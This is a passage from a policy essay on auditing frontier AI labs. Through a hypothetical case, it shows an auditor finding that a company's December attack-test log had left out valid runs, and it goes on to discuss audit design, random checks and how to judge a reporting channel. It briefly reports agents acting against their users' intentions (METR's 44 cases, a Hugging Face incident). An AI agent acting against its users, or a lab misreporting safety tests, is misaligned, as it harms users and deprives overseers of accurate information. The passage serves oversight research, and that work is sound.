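The office therefore asks for an on-site check of five models' test records, so that the request doesn't single out N4. Lindqvist had accepted the December figures, so a different auditor, Kofi Mensah, does the work. California's new auditor law likewise bars auditors from evaluating their own prior work, according to Mondaq.

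Mensah starts on 14 June. Within four days he has matched the computing bills to 85 runs and found the missing 25 in a backup. Nine of them used a faulty simulation that let every attack through, so the testers were right to exclude those. The other 16 were valid, and the attack succeeded in five of them. The correct result was 12 successes in 76 runs, a success rate of 16% rather than 12%.

Weil is right that valid runs were missing, but the true success rate is only slightly higher than the reported one, so on 25 June officials leave their warning to utilities unchanged. They also refer the December report to prosecutors because it called the log complete. The prosecutors would have to show that someone at Northmere knew this was false. Officials would have had to choose between Weil's word and the company's without Mensah, and they would have had no precise statement to compare with the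 records without the signed December report. A new test of N4 would have measured its abilities in June but would not have shown what its testers had left out.

### What the combination costs

Combining methods means more people learn the secret. If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 6% with 12 people and 18% with 40. Most people should therefore get only the part they need, as when Haddad's office received one page on the monitoring and only two officials read the rest.

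Companies will complain about answering the same question for an intake office, an auditor and a foreign testing institute. Much of this repetition is avoidable if each company appoints one person to coordinate all requests, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, and if the reviewers share a list of the records they have already seen.

Repeating a check is worthwhile only if the second check could catch what the first one missed. In the earlier example, a clean audit lowered the chance of a serious fault at Northmere from 20% to about 5%. A second clean check that is just as good and fully independent would lower it to about 1%. If both reviewers worked from the same incomplete log, the second check might add almost nothing, and officials who treated the two results as independent would be far too confident.

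Skilled auditors are scarce. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI, which took part in the first double-blind test, was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff. Demand for audits is growing much faster than organisations of that size can expand. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of December. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

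Governments therefore can't send an auditor to check every report. They could check every report of a serious incident and a random tenth of the rest. A company that files ten routine reports a year would then have a 65% chance of having at least one checked, and wouldn't know in advance which.

Random selection for audits also avoids punishing companies for candour. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. They would probably also share less if each early warning led to an on-site audit. The office should tell companies in advance that a minor warning doesn't by itself make an audit more likely.

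The most serious drawback is that a clean audit may make officials stop asking questions, as British regulators did after a favourable report on the bank HBOS. AI audits justify less confidence than bank audits because the methods are newer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is hard to make sure results are informative outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that results are less reliable for groups of agents, which were involved in the worst incidents of 2026, than for single models.

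When officials accept a clean result, they should write down what would make them reopen the question, such as a new model version, a dismissed alert or an employee complaint. They should also set an expiry date for the result. If Haddad's office had done this in December, Weil's complaint would have reopened the N4 file automatically, whatever officials thought of him.

### Who should judge whether it works

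The company, the auditor and the intake office all have reasons to call the arrangement a success, so somebody else should judge it. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its staff could read the confidential reports and publish yearly figures. It has less AI expertise than the testing centre, but it can hire advisers, and most of the work is comparing dates and documents.

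Without publication, outsiders can't tell a good decision from a favour. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that when the review process is secret, people may suspect cronyism whether officials clear a model or block it. Yearly figures would give outsiders something to check, though they wouldn't remove that suspicion.

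| Sign | A reason to worry | How the figure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to notification, counted from the event and from its discovery | Companies report quickly after discovery, but discover events weeks late | A company can delay calling something a discovery |
| Share of auditors' requests refused | The share rises, or refusals cluster around one subject | Auditors stop asking for what they expect the company to refuse |
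| Findings later contradicted | Later evidence keeps showing that risks were higher than reported | The figure stays at zero if nobody checks again |
| Incidents that outsiders found first | Officials often learn of incidents from victims or newspapers | Outsiders miss most incidents inside a company |
| Time from a finding to a tested repair | Companies announce repairs that nobody has tested | Easy repairs hide the slow ones in an average |

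The number of reports is a poor guide to how many incidents the channel misses. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting is voluntary. The judge can roughly estimate the share of incidents reported by comparing the reports with incidents discovered some other way. If auditors reading random transcripts find 20 reportable incidents, and the company had already reported 12 of them, the channel is probably catching about 60%.

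There have been enough incidents to make such a comparison possible. METR reviewed four companies and documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically, which would give the judge a list to compare with what officials received.

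The judge should also track whether anyone acts on the findings. CBS News' *They didn't just ignore audit warnings* found that California's agencies carry out about three-quarters of the State Auditor's recommendations, while the legislature enacts only about a quarter of those addressed to it. Agencies, unlike lawmakers, have to explain publicly why they haven't acted. Other differences may contribute to the gap, since passing a law is harder than changing a procedure, but a duty to explain adds little work. The auditor's office used to publish a list of recommendations that lawmakers had ignored, but it was voluntary and ended in 2022 after the State Auditor retired. A law should therefore require the yearly figures on AI reporting, along with a public explanation for every serious finding still open after a set period.
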